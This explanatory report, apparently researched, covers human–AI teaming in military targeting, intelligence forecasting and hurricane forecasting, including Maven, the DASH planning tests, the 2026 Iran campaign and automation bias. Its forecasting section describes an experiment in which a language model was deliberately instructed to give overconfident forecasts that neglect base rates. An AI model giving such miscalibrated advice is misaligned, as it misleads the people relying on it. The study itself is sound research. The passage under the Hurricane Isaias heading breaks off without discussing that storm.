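# Human–AI teaming in high-stakes security decisions and the risk of dependence on AI

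## What does it mean for people and AI to make security decisions together?

In human–AI teaming, a person or group and an AI system contribute to the same decision. In security work, that decision may be whether to strike a target, how to interpret an intelligence report, or where to send ambulances after an earthquake. Much of the AI in this work consists of decision-support systems, which analyse information or recommend action but leave the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without a person's approval, though it may use the same sensors and image-recognition models.

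### One decision, stage by stage

Suppose a truck-mounted missile launcher has fired once from a wooded valley and driven off. A headquarters expects it to fire again. The commander can order a strike, keep watching in the hope that the launcher leads to a depot, or pull friendly troops out of range.

The first stage is bringing together drone video, satellite images and written reports, which arrive from different places and in different formats. In the US armed forces, much of that work now runs through the Maven Smart System, a platform that the government owns and the company Palantir developed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Maven aggregates intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps. During the 2026 war with Iran, specialists at US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, built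 a Maven tool that gathered State Department cables and summarised the ones likely to affect access to bases or airspace, according to a single official cited in *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* (The Vanguard USA, 2026).

The next step is interpretation. A long shape under the trees may be a launcher or a timber lorry. Image-recognition software gives the shape a label and a score, and other software may link it to a vehicle that a drone filmed on a nearby road an hour earlier. An analyst then accepts the label or asks for another look.

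The staff then generates options for the commander, which military planners call courses of action. Software can match aircraft to distance, fuel and weapons, then rank the results. At Nellis Air Force Base in 2025, an AI tool built courses of action far faster than human planners, according to an essay in War on the Rocks, a US online journal of defence analysis. The vendor had cleaned the data beforehand, and experienced operators still had to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some plans unworkable.

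A person decides whether to authorise an action, and can accept, change or reject what the staff proposes. Software can assemble the information for that decision, for instance by listing the buildings near the target, but if it gave the order it would no longer be decision support.

The last stage is acting. Aircrew fly the mission, and software may help to route forces and allocate supplies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) lists both uses among the current tasks of military decision support. New images of the valley then start the cycle again at the first stage.

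### Levels of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a widely used vocabulary for dividing such work. It sorts the functions a machine can take over into four classes: information acquisition, information analysis, decision and action selection, and action implementation. The third class combines drafting options with choosing among them, which armed forces usually keep separate because responsibility falls on the person who chooses.

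Each class can run anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For decision and action selection the paper gives a ten-step scale, which builds on earlier work by Sheridan:

| Step | What the computer does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
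| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

Military writers more often speak of loops. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person approves it, as in steps 2 to 5. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it, as in step 6. In both cases, the officer can see the same suggestion on the same screen. But if the officer doesn't respond, because they are distracted, unsure or have forty other suggestions waiting, the system lets the launcher drive away at step 5 and fires the missile at step 6.

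An institution can also move a task from one step to another. Army Cyber Command, which defends the US Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, is building a workforce of AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions to complete a task. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a human in the loop safeguards all of the agents' work for now, while his headquarters decides, daily and weekly, what they may do alone (MeriTalk, *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*, 2026).

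In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) wants such movement to happen during operations too. She would keep people in the loop for decisions that commit a force or risk escalation, and put them on the loop where speed matters most. That seems reasonable in theory, but everyone on shift would have to know which arrangement applied at any given moment.

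Parasuraman and colleagues proposed that designers choose a level of automation by asking first how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and then how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision would be. Their reason was that automation changes human work and can add new demands for coordination, rather than simply removing work. They also noted that a single system can have a different level for each class of function. In the launcher case, the software might do nearly all of the collecting and interpreting, offer three options, and have no part in the strike. "Human in the loop" would be accurate for that headquarters, but would describe only the end of the process.

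### How advice can settle a decision

Suppose the software has found forty possible sightings of the launcher and shows the commander the three with the highest scores. If the real launcher ranks eleventh, the commander won't be shown it, and could hit a timber lorry by mistake even after studying all three sightings carefully.

Let *p* be the probability that the shortlist contains the right answer, and *q* the probability that the commander picks it when it is there. A commander who stays within the list is right with probability *p* × *q*. If *p* is 0.8, a commander who never chooses wrongly from the list still succeeds only 80 per cent of the time, and taking more care at the moment of approval cannot raise that figure. Looking outside the list might, but it takes time, access to the raw material, and enough skill to suspect that something is missing. It also depends on whether the display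 highlights three sightings while leaving the other thirty-seven visible, or filters those out.

A ranking can also reflect priorities that nobody chose. Peter Layton's *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (RUSI, 2025) describes this effect in Israel's use of Lavender, a system that searches for suspected combatants in Gaza. Layton writes that foot soldiers came to dominate the attack lists because they could be found more quickly than senior commanders, even though the commanders mattered more. He also argues that armies that plan with software may drift towards slow wars of attrition, because software can count losses of men and equipment but cannot measure surprise or an enemy's will to fight. He offers Ukraine in 2023 as a possible example but concedes that the link is unprovable, so this second argument is best treated as a hypothesis.

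Kahn and colleagues give a competing account of Lavender. They think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted. If so, people did make the decision, but some of them made it earlier. Whoever sets the score at which a name goes on the list decides part of every later case, and the officer who approves a single strike may never have seen that choice. Annett calls this kind of influence, over framing, thresholds and intent, "human near the loop".

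Commanders have never seen everything. Their staffs choose what to show them, and often choose badly. According to the War on the Rocks essay, the US Army found that commanders routinely leave briefings without the knowledge they need because their staffs present unrefined data. A good AI filter would improve on that. But a commander can ask an intelligence officer what she left out and why, and the logistics officer may contradict her in the same meeting. Commanders can question an AI's ranked list only if its designers have built in a way to do so.

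### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Kahn and colleagues divide the resulting mistakes into two types. An error of commission is acting on wrong guidance, for example when software labels a lorry a launcher and an officer approves the strike although the video shows logs on the trailer. An error of omission is failing to act because the software raised no alert, for example when nobody checks a valley it didn't flag.

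The word "warrants" matters in that definition because an officer who follows a system with a strong record, and has no evidence against it in the case at hand, will sometimes be wrong without being biased. A bad outcome therefore does not prove automation bias. Judging whether the officer was biased also requires knowing how accurate the system was and what other evidence the officer could have seen.

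Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake, rejecting a machine's advice when following it would have been better. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, the American cruiser that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own judgement instead.

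A crew might over-trust a system on routine days and refuse to rely on it in a crisis, so correcting one fault does not guarantee the absence of the other. Institutions want calibrated reliance, which means following advice when it is likely to be right and rejecting it when it is likely to be wrong.

### What is in service in late 2026

Maven, the most widely reported of the American systems, uses image recognition and data integration to help staffs identify targets. It is named after Project Maven, the Pentagon's first flagship AI initiative. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reports that James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put its users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. Harper also reports that in March the deputy defence secretary ordered that Maven become a formal programme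 of record by the end of the fiscal year. Harper wrote eight days before that deadline and did not report that the change was complete. On 1 October, a new licence opened Maven to every command in the Marine Corps, including the reserves. Terrill notes that the earlier licence covered only certain commands, and only on the military's secret-level network.

GenAI.mil is a more ordinary tool with a much larger audience. Through this portal, more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and passed one million users in two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* (2026). (The Trump administration uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense; officially changing the name would require an act of Congress.) On 31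 August 2026 the department added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for military staff. According to Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, ChatGPT Mil is meant for unclassified, document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Such work is quite different from choosing targets, though a planning document may shape the options that a commander later sees.

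Both efforts now fall under the AI Acceleration Strategy, which Secretary Pete Hegseth announced in January 2026. The strategy has three pillars (warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations) and seven "Pace-Setting Projects", according to the Department of War's *Release of the War Department’s AI Acceleration Strategy*.

The second project, Agent Network, launched in June. Its agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. This would keep a human in the loop at the authorising stage but heavily automate the three stages before it.

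The June launch announcements are weak evidence that commanders everywhere were already working this way by the autumn. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) describes a phased approach that begins with a framework for agents and deploys the first targeting agents within the first year.

Other countries field similar systems. Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield sensor data, let staff query it and recommend action, according to Kahn and colleagues. Israel has used Lavender and Gospel to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza. The public evidence on China concerns intentions more than practice. The War on the Rocks essay cites procurement documents that present AI decision support partly as a way to make up for perceived weaknesses in the Chinese officer corps.

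### Use and dependence

An institution depends on a system when it can no longer do a task acceptably without it, or can no longer tell when the system is wrong. User counts do not measure this dependence, only how far the system has spread.

The Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for filing situation reports, the routine messages in which a unit tells its headquarters where it is and what is happening, with a Maven application. Of two battalions that file this way every day, one might use Maven without depending on it, while the other depends on it. If the network failed for two days, the first would write its reports by hand and read them over the radio, and clerks at headquarters would plot them on a map. This would be slower, but it would work. The second would have nobody who had ever written such a report, and nobody at its headquarters who could plot one. If the network stayed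 up but the application showed a company in the wrong valley, the first battalion would have people who would notice. The two battalions' records of log-ins and reports filed would be identical until something went wrong.

A military can also lose its fallback gradually, through decisions that each make sense. According to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems that the military used to analyse data. There are good reasons to retire the old systems, since staff need less training and do less copying between screens when there are fewer of them. But some of those systems may also have been backups if Maven failed, and the people who remember how to run them will move on to other posts.

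## Can AI assistance change the outcome of a military or intelligence decision?

The most direct claim that AI has changed outcomes in war comes from Air Force Special Operations Command. When the war with Iran began in February 2026, the command had Top Secret intelligence that could help its drones and aircraft avoid Iranian threats, but a person needed 20 to 30 minutes to get it to a crew. *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that a small team used AI tools to convert the data to the lower Secret level and put it in the cockpit within two to three seconds. An aircraft flying at 300 miles an hour covers 100 miles in 20 minutes, so under the old process a crew could easily have passed a missile battery before the warning arrived.

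The command's head, Lieutenant General Michael Conley, told a Senate committee in May that he had data indicating the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days. Without the data, nobody outside the command can tell how many it saved, or how many crews would have avoided the threat anyway. But it is plausible that the tool helped, because crews got the same intelligence as before, early enough to turn away.

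### The case for AI help

Commanders mention speed more than any other advantage. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the American campaign against Iran, said that AI tools do in seconds what used to take hours or even days, though DefenseScoop notes that he did not name a specific system. After a strike, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new target list in minutes, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). US officials argue that this speed let them keep hitting Iranian forces before those forces could recover.

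Software can also examine far more material than people can. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) recounts how, before Project Maven, analysts searched drone video frame by frame for objects that might appear for only a moment. After several hours of watching, an analyst will miss some of them.

Software can be useful here even if it is worse than the analyst at recognising objects. In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg, 2024), Manson reported that soldiers of the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, against about 60 per cent for the Maven software, which fell below 30 per cent in snow. Those figures are old and a poor guide to the version in service in late 2026. But suppose they still held, 100 tanks were spread evenly through a set of images, and the soldiers had time to look at only a tenth of the images. The soldiers would find about 8 tanks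 and the software about 60. Someone would have to check the software's false alarms, but that is less work than going through every image.

Advocates of wider use can add that refusing AI assistance is also a decision with consequences. An enemy launcher can move before the staff finishes reading the evidence, and a commander without AI still has to act on whatever part they have read.

### When advice changes an outcome

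Most published evidence measures output, such as targets processed, plans written or minutes saved, rather than outcomes, meaning what the decision was meant to achieve. For the mobile launcher hidden in a valley, the outcome is whether it fires again and who gets hurt, not how many sightings the software sorted.

AI advice can change the outcome of a military or intelligence decision only if it differs from what the staff would have done by default, it arrives in time, and the commander accepts it. If the advice is wrong, the change will be for the worse.

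Suppose the advice differs from the default in 20 per cent of decisions. In 90 per cent of those it arrives in time, and commanders accept half of what arrives. The advice is right 80 per cent of the time. Let *gain* be the benefit when right advice replaces the default, and *loss* the cost when wrong advice does. The average effect per decision is then:

0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 × (0.8 × gain − 0.2 × loss)

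Over 1,000 decisions, the advice differs from the default in 200. It arrives in time in 180 of those, and decision-makers accept it in 90. It improves 72 decisions and worsens 18, so it does net harm if the average loss from a worsened decision is more than four times the average gain from an improved one. If each improved decision saves two lives and each worsened one causes ten deaths, the software saves 144 lives but causes 180 deaths, even though it improves four out of five of the decisions it changes.

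Faster delivery wouldn't change that balance in this example. If all the advice arrived in time, it would improve 80 decisions and spoil 20, so the benefit or the harm would grow by a ninth. Conley's crews, by contrast, faced a delay of 20 to 30 minutes. Many warnings must have come too late to use, so cutting the delay could turn almost worthless help into decisive help.

The calculation also assumes that commanders accept right and wrong advice equally often, but human review is supposed to make them accept right advice more often. If they accepted 60 per cent of the right advice and 30 per cent of the wrong, the software would do net harm only if the loss were more than eight times the gain. If they accepted wrong advice more often than right advice, that limit would fall below four.

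The figure of 80 per cent applies only to cases in which the software and the staff disagree, and a system's overall accuracy can be much higher. For example, the software might be right on 95 per cent of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a vehicle is a launcher, and the staff on 90 per cent. If their mistakes are independent, the software is right and the staff wrong on 95 questions, and the reverse is true on 45. The software is therefore right in only about 68 per cent of disagreements. Following it in those cases would be harmful on average if the loss when it is wrong were a little over twice the gain when it is right.

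AI advice that matches what staff would have decided without it can still be worth paying for, because it may let a smaller staff reach the same decision. This saves labour but doesn't change the outcome unless the staff use the time saved well.

### The planning experiments at Nellis

The test in which an AI tool outplanned human staff was the third in a US Air Force series called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* is the Air Force's own account of it. Seven teams, six of them from industry, brought software to an unclassified site in Las Vegas and worked with American, Canadian and British operators on problems that included long-range strikes and moving aircraft to new bases. The software produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid".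 People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans met that standard.

Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, explained this large difference in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). Both sides received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, covering the commander's intent and the performance of missiles and jammers. The people often forgot or misremembered details under pressure. "The computer does not forget," Ohlund said. A real headquarters in a crisis also has to absorb a lot of unfamiliar material quickly, so AI could well have the same advantage there.

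Other parts of the set-up gave the machines a more artificial advantage. The company behind the 97 per cent figure had cleaned the data and translated the narrative passages for its software. The organisers deliberately gave operators problems outside their normal training, on substitutes for their usual classified networks. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so people introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed.

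The 97 per cent is also the best tool's score, compared with a typical score for people. Henley does not report the other tools' results or how many plans the Air Force judged. If several tools of similar quality take a short test, luck alone will make one look better than it is, and this effect is larger when there are fewer plans.

Even taken at face value, the gap in viability overstates the gap in outcomes, because a commander carries out one plan and staffs usually offer several. If a staff offers three plans, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one is viable is about 86 per cent. The true figure is likely to be lower, since the plans probably don't fail independently. One misread spreadsheet can make all three unviable. Even so, a staff that can tell its good plans from its bad ones loses less than the percentages imply.

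The previous run, DASH 2, gave more mixed results. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), staff generated three plans in about 16 minutes and AI tools generated ten in roughly eight seconds, but some of the AI plans would not have worked. The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Air University's official summary, *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Both accounts can be true, because people also make unworkable plans. But a commander can make little use of 6,000 solutions unless something sorts them, and someone who doesn't know sensors is unlikely to notice that a plan uses the wrong one.

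Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools in DASH 3 was ready for operational use. In the Air Force's scheme, generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. War on the Rocks describes the whole process as a two-week sprint, and a tool that did this well after two weeks might do much better after a year.

The published comparison also pits software against people, so it does not show how much better people planned with the software than without it. Elizabeth Frost, an Air Force research psychologist who worked on the series, predicted in the Dayton Daily News article *Air Force advances AI tools, thanks in part to Wright-Patt AFRL* that teams of people and machines would beat either alone. A later run in 2026 put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and collected data on workload, but ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH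 Experiment* gives no new accuracy figures.

### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The 18th Airborne Corps offers the best-known evidence that AI can replace labour in targeting. The corps helped develop Maven through the Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which soldiers practised finding, approving and firing at targets, first in simulation and then with live rounds. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reports that the corps matched the performance of the time-critical targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, widely regarded as the most efficient in US military history. The corps used roughly 20 people in its cell, compared with more than 2,000 staff for the cell in Iraq.

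Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one exercise. They studied how the army built the system and chose not to publish details of its use, so readers cannot tell what "performance" meant or how it was measured. The comparison is also between an exercise and a war, and practice targets do not return fire or have civilians living nearby. The headcount also excludes the people at more than 20 companies who made the software work.

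Still, even if the true saving were only tenfold rather than a hundredfold, a headquarters could move most of its targeting staff to other work, or become small enough to hide.

The general who championed the project judged progress by the efficiency of targeting, which measures output, not whether the targets were better chosen. Army leaders then set a goal of 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike it. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That is plenty of time for a tank in an empty field but very little for a building that might have been sold since the last survey.

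### Thirteen thousand targets in Iran

The Iran campaign extended this way of working to a large war. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said at a briefing on 2 March (Department of War transcript, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*). The total passed 13,000 in 38 days, according to the White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026), an average of about 340 a day.

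These counts cover the whole campaign, and no official figure shows how many strikes depended on AI. Caine said the opening attack resulted from months, and in some cases years, of planning against that set of targets. The slower pace of the second day fits his account. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said US forces struck more than 1,250 targets in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, so they hit roughly four-fifths of those targets on the first day.

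AI also had some part in the preparation. According to Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), two unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven, combined with Anthropic's language model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets with coordinates and ranked them by importance. But a staff with months to prepare would have found many of the same bases and radar sites without AI, so much of that advice may have matched what the staff would have decided anyway.

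AI is more likely to have had an effect on strikes against what the military calls dynamic targets, which come up during a campaign and may soon move. About 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to Shafaq News' *US hits 13K+ targets Epic Fury operation against Iran* (2026). That is more than 100 a day. Late advice is useless against a launcher that will drive off in ten minutes, so AI may have made possible strikes that a slower staff would have missed.

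At the start of the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth listed its aims as destroying Iran's missiles, missile production and navy, and keeping Iran from ever having nuclear weapons. In April, Caine said that US forces had achieved their military objectives, and the White House claimed that most of Iran's ballistic missiles and launcher vehicles had been destroyed. There is evidence that the strikes had a real effect. Central Command said that Iranian missile and drone launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent by 25 March. Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* cites this figure alongside data showing a steep drop in the first four days.

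Classified US assessments from early May suggest otherwise. People who knew their contents told the New York Times that Iran still had about 70 per cent of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missile stockpile, and had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz (*U.S. intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*, The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A White House spokesperson answered that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or a mouthpiece for the Revolutionary Guard. An earlier assessment, which Britzky, Bertrand and colleagues reported for CNN, estimated that roughly half the launchers had survived, though that count may have included some that Iran could not reach because they were underground.

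A launcher behind a collapsed tunnel entrance cannot fire, which lowers the launch rate, but it counts as a survivor if Iran digs it out in May. The figures for launch rates and for surviving launchers could therefore both be broadly right. But the war aim was to destroy the missiles, and a lower launch rate does not show that they were destroyed.

So many survived mainly because the US military had a limited stock of bunker-busting bombs and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China and North Korea. So it often sealed the entrances of underground sites instead of destroying what was inside, with mixed results. In the sum above, the gain from good targeting advice shrinks when a force lacks the weapons to act on it fully. Software might have helped by picking the few tunnels most worth a bunker-buster, but finding a hundred more would not have helped much.

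*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that by late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few tankers that risked crossing the strait. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military victory. That is a good criticism of the leaders, but it doesn't show that the software failed or made no difference. Without it, the United States might have destroyed fewer launchers and lost more aircraft. There is no second campaign without AI for comparison, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

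A count of targets also leaves out how many civilians were spared. According to the UN and Iranian officials cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), a missile killed at least 168 people at a school in Minab on the first day. That missile would add as much to the count as one that hit a launcher. In principle, faster analysis could protect civilians by giving staff time to check who is in a building. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, looked for signs of this in the early use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced. The number and kind of strikes may also have changed, so the timing alone cannot show that AI caused the rise, but it doesn't support the claim that AI made the strikes safer.

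### Forecasts and intelligence

Much intelligence work involves estimating probabilities rather than choosing targets. An analyst might estimate the chance that a neighbouring country will invade by spring, or that a militia will attack an embassy. These estimates are easier to study than strikes, because researchers can ask many people the same question and wait to see what happens.

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports such an experiment with 991 people. Some could consult a language model instructed to forecast carefully. Others had a model instructed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened before). A control group had an older model that offered no forecasts. Both assistants improved accuracy by roughly a quarter compared with the control group. One unusual question heavily affected the results, and without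 it the careful assistant helped more than the overconfident one.

Surprisingly, even an adviser designed to be bad helped, perhaps because arguing with it made people think harder, or because its general knowledge was useful despite its poor judgement. The experiment is evidence that AI help can improve ordinary people's forecasts on questions with clear answers. Professional analysts with secret sources start from a different baseline and may gain less.

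Some tournaments compare AI systems with human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger and colleagues, 2024) uses questions whose answers are unknown when forecasts are submitted, so a model cannot have seen the answers in training. At its launch, superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy, beat the best language model. They were still ahead in October 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, extended the trend in average scores and projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026. Models have improved greatly since the original test, so the 2024 ranking is a poor guide to who would win now.

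A better forecast doesn't always change a decision. Suppose a government will evacuate its embassy if the chance of an attack exceeds 20 per cent. If an AI system correctly raises the estimate from 4 to 8 per cent, the forecast improves but the staff stay. A correction from 15 to 25 per cent would lead the government to evacuate them. Average accuracy across a forecasting tournament doesn't measure how often a system makes corrections that would change a decision.

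The hardest intelligence questions also have very little data behind them. A model can learn from thousands of past months how often fighting in a region gets worse. It has far less data for predicting whether a particular leader who has never started a war will start one this winter. The few precedents differ from the present case in ways that may matter, and the best evidence may be in a conversation that nobody recorded. A good tournament score on questions about regional fighting is therefore only weak evidence that a model can predict one leader's decision.

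An agency could not easily tell from its own experience that one forecaster is right 80 per cent of the time and another 70 per cent. By the usual statistical standards (a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference that isn't there and a 20 per cent risk of missing one that is), it would need about 290 separate questions for each forecaster. A busy agency might collect that many answers on monthly troop movements within a few years, but decisions to invade are too rare for it ever to collect 290.

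For those questions, an AI system's percentage estimate deserves less weight than material an analyst can check for herself. She can read a precedent the system has found, or a report that contradicts the agency's view, and decide whether it changes her mind.

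## Can AI assistance change the outcome of a disaster or an epidemic?

Tropical cyclones (hurricanes and typhoons) are a good case for studying what AI adds to emergency decisions, because forecasters find out within days how accurate they were. While a storm is active, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) forecasts its position and top wind speed every six hours, up to five days ahead, and it later publishes the errors. Invasions are too rare for an agency to learn how far to trust its forecasts of them. There is less evidence on the other tasks AI helps with, which are detecting fires and outbreaks early, assessing damage and allocating aid.

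### How forecasters use a learned weather model

A physics-based weather model starts from the current state of the atmosphere and uses a supercomputer to solve the equations that govern how air moves and heats up. A learned model starts from the same conditions but estimates what tends to follow from them without solving those equations. It learns to do this from reanalyses, which reconstruct decades of the world's weather. Once trained, it runs very quickly. Google DeepMind's model can produce 1,000 scenarios for a single cyclone, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*.

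In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that physics-based and learned models make different types of error, which makes them useful together. If a physics-based model puts a storm 40 miles too far west and a learned model puts it 30 miles too far east, their average is 5 miles too far west. If both are too far west, their average can't be more accurate than the better model.

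Forecasters call such combinations consensus aids. One of the best, HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects for its known biases. A specialist compares the aids with data from satellites and from aircraft flying through the storm, and writes the official forecast. The forecast goes out three hours after the observations it starts from. The GFS, the main American physics-based model, finishes its run about an hour later, so the specialist has to use the previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

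The NHC first used AI models in its operations in June 2025. It added DeepMind's to some of its consensus aids in 2026.

### The scores for 2025

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the official results. The table shows the average errors of Atlantic forecasts that all three sources made at the same times. Track errors are in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each), and intensity errors (errors in top wind speed) are in knots.

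| Hours ahead | Track: NHC | Track: DeepMind | Track: GFS | Intensity: NHC | Intensity: DeepMind | Intensity: GFS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 9.4 | 12.8 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 12.3 | 20.2 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 | 14.6 | 14.6 | 25.8 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 | 20.4 | 21.9 | 32.2 |

In three-day forecasts, DeepMind's track error was 18 per cent smaller than the NHC's. At five days the NHC was slightly ahead, and the European physics-based model, with an average track error of 174.5 nautical miles, was about as good as DeepMind's. The five-day averages cover only 59 forecasts of a handful of storms, so small differences between them mean little. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's track forecasts were better than the NHC's from two days onwards (by 22 per cent at five days), but the NHC's intensity forecasts were better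 at every range.

In 2025, specialists who could see DeepMind's forecast of a storm's track often published a less accurate one. Hogsett says that the official forecast surpasses any individual model, but that was not true of track forecasts that year.

Besides the model being new, forecasters had another reason not to follow its every shift. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, explains that the National Hurricane Center (NHC) knowingly gives up some accuracy for consistency, because a model's forecast can swing back and forth between runs. A county can't order an evacuation at noon, cancel it at six and order it again at midnight. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had by far the lowest track errors, but its early forecasts shifted far more than the NHC's. A specialist who waits to see whether a shift is real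 will have a larger average error, but may still give an emergency manager the more useful forecast.

It is harder to tell whether AI improved the official forecasts. Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that the NHC's Atlantic track forecasts set accuracy records at every range in 2024, the year before AI models entered its operations. The 2025 forecasts beat the five-year average but set no records.

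Storms also differ in difficulty, so the NHC compares its errors with those of a simple baseline that knows only how past storms behaved and what the present one is doing. Skill is the percentage by which a forecast improves on that baseline:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

The NHC's five-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic were more skilful in 2025 than in 2020–2024, although their average error rose from 13.6 to 20.4 knots. The storms were much harder to forecast. The baseline's error rose from 19.9 to 37.8 knots, and three of the season's five hurricanes reached Category 5, the highest on the scale. The NHC's error was 32 per cent below the baseline's in 2020–2024 and 46 per cent below it in 2025. Part of this gain in skill may be due to DeepMind's model, but there is no official forecast made without it for comparison.

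### Good at track, bad at intensity

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts has a learned model that did less well than DeepMind's. In 2025 it predicted storm tracks better than the centre's physics-based model but showed no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). An emergency manager who trusted its intensity forecasts because its track forecasts were accurate would have prepared for much weaker winds than those that arrived.

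The training data is probably part of the problem. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) found that a widely used reanalysis understates cyclone winds by more than the two AI models it tested do. Those models had received further training on better data, but they still understated the winds.

The European model's intensity forecasts may be fairly easy to correct. In *AIFS-TC*, Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026) describe a correction that brings them close to the best in operational use. They say the language model Claude Fable 5 designed and built it in a few hours, with a few prompts from one scientist. Lowry writes that it cut the intensity error to a third of its original size in tests on the 2025 storms. Those storms had already happened, and the correction does not yet cover the centre's ensembles, the sets of many forecasts that professionals rely on most.

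### Hurricane Isaias

The NHC published its 2025 verification in late March 2026, so official scores for 2026 are likely to follow in spring 2027. Lowry obtained unofficial figures from James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, that cover the Atlantic and much of the Pacific up to 6 September. In these figures, DeepMind's track forecasts were up to 30 per cent better than the NHC's at five days. The Atlantic contributed little to the season's evidence because it had ten named storms and one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026).

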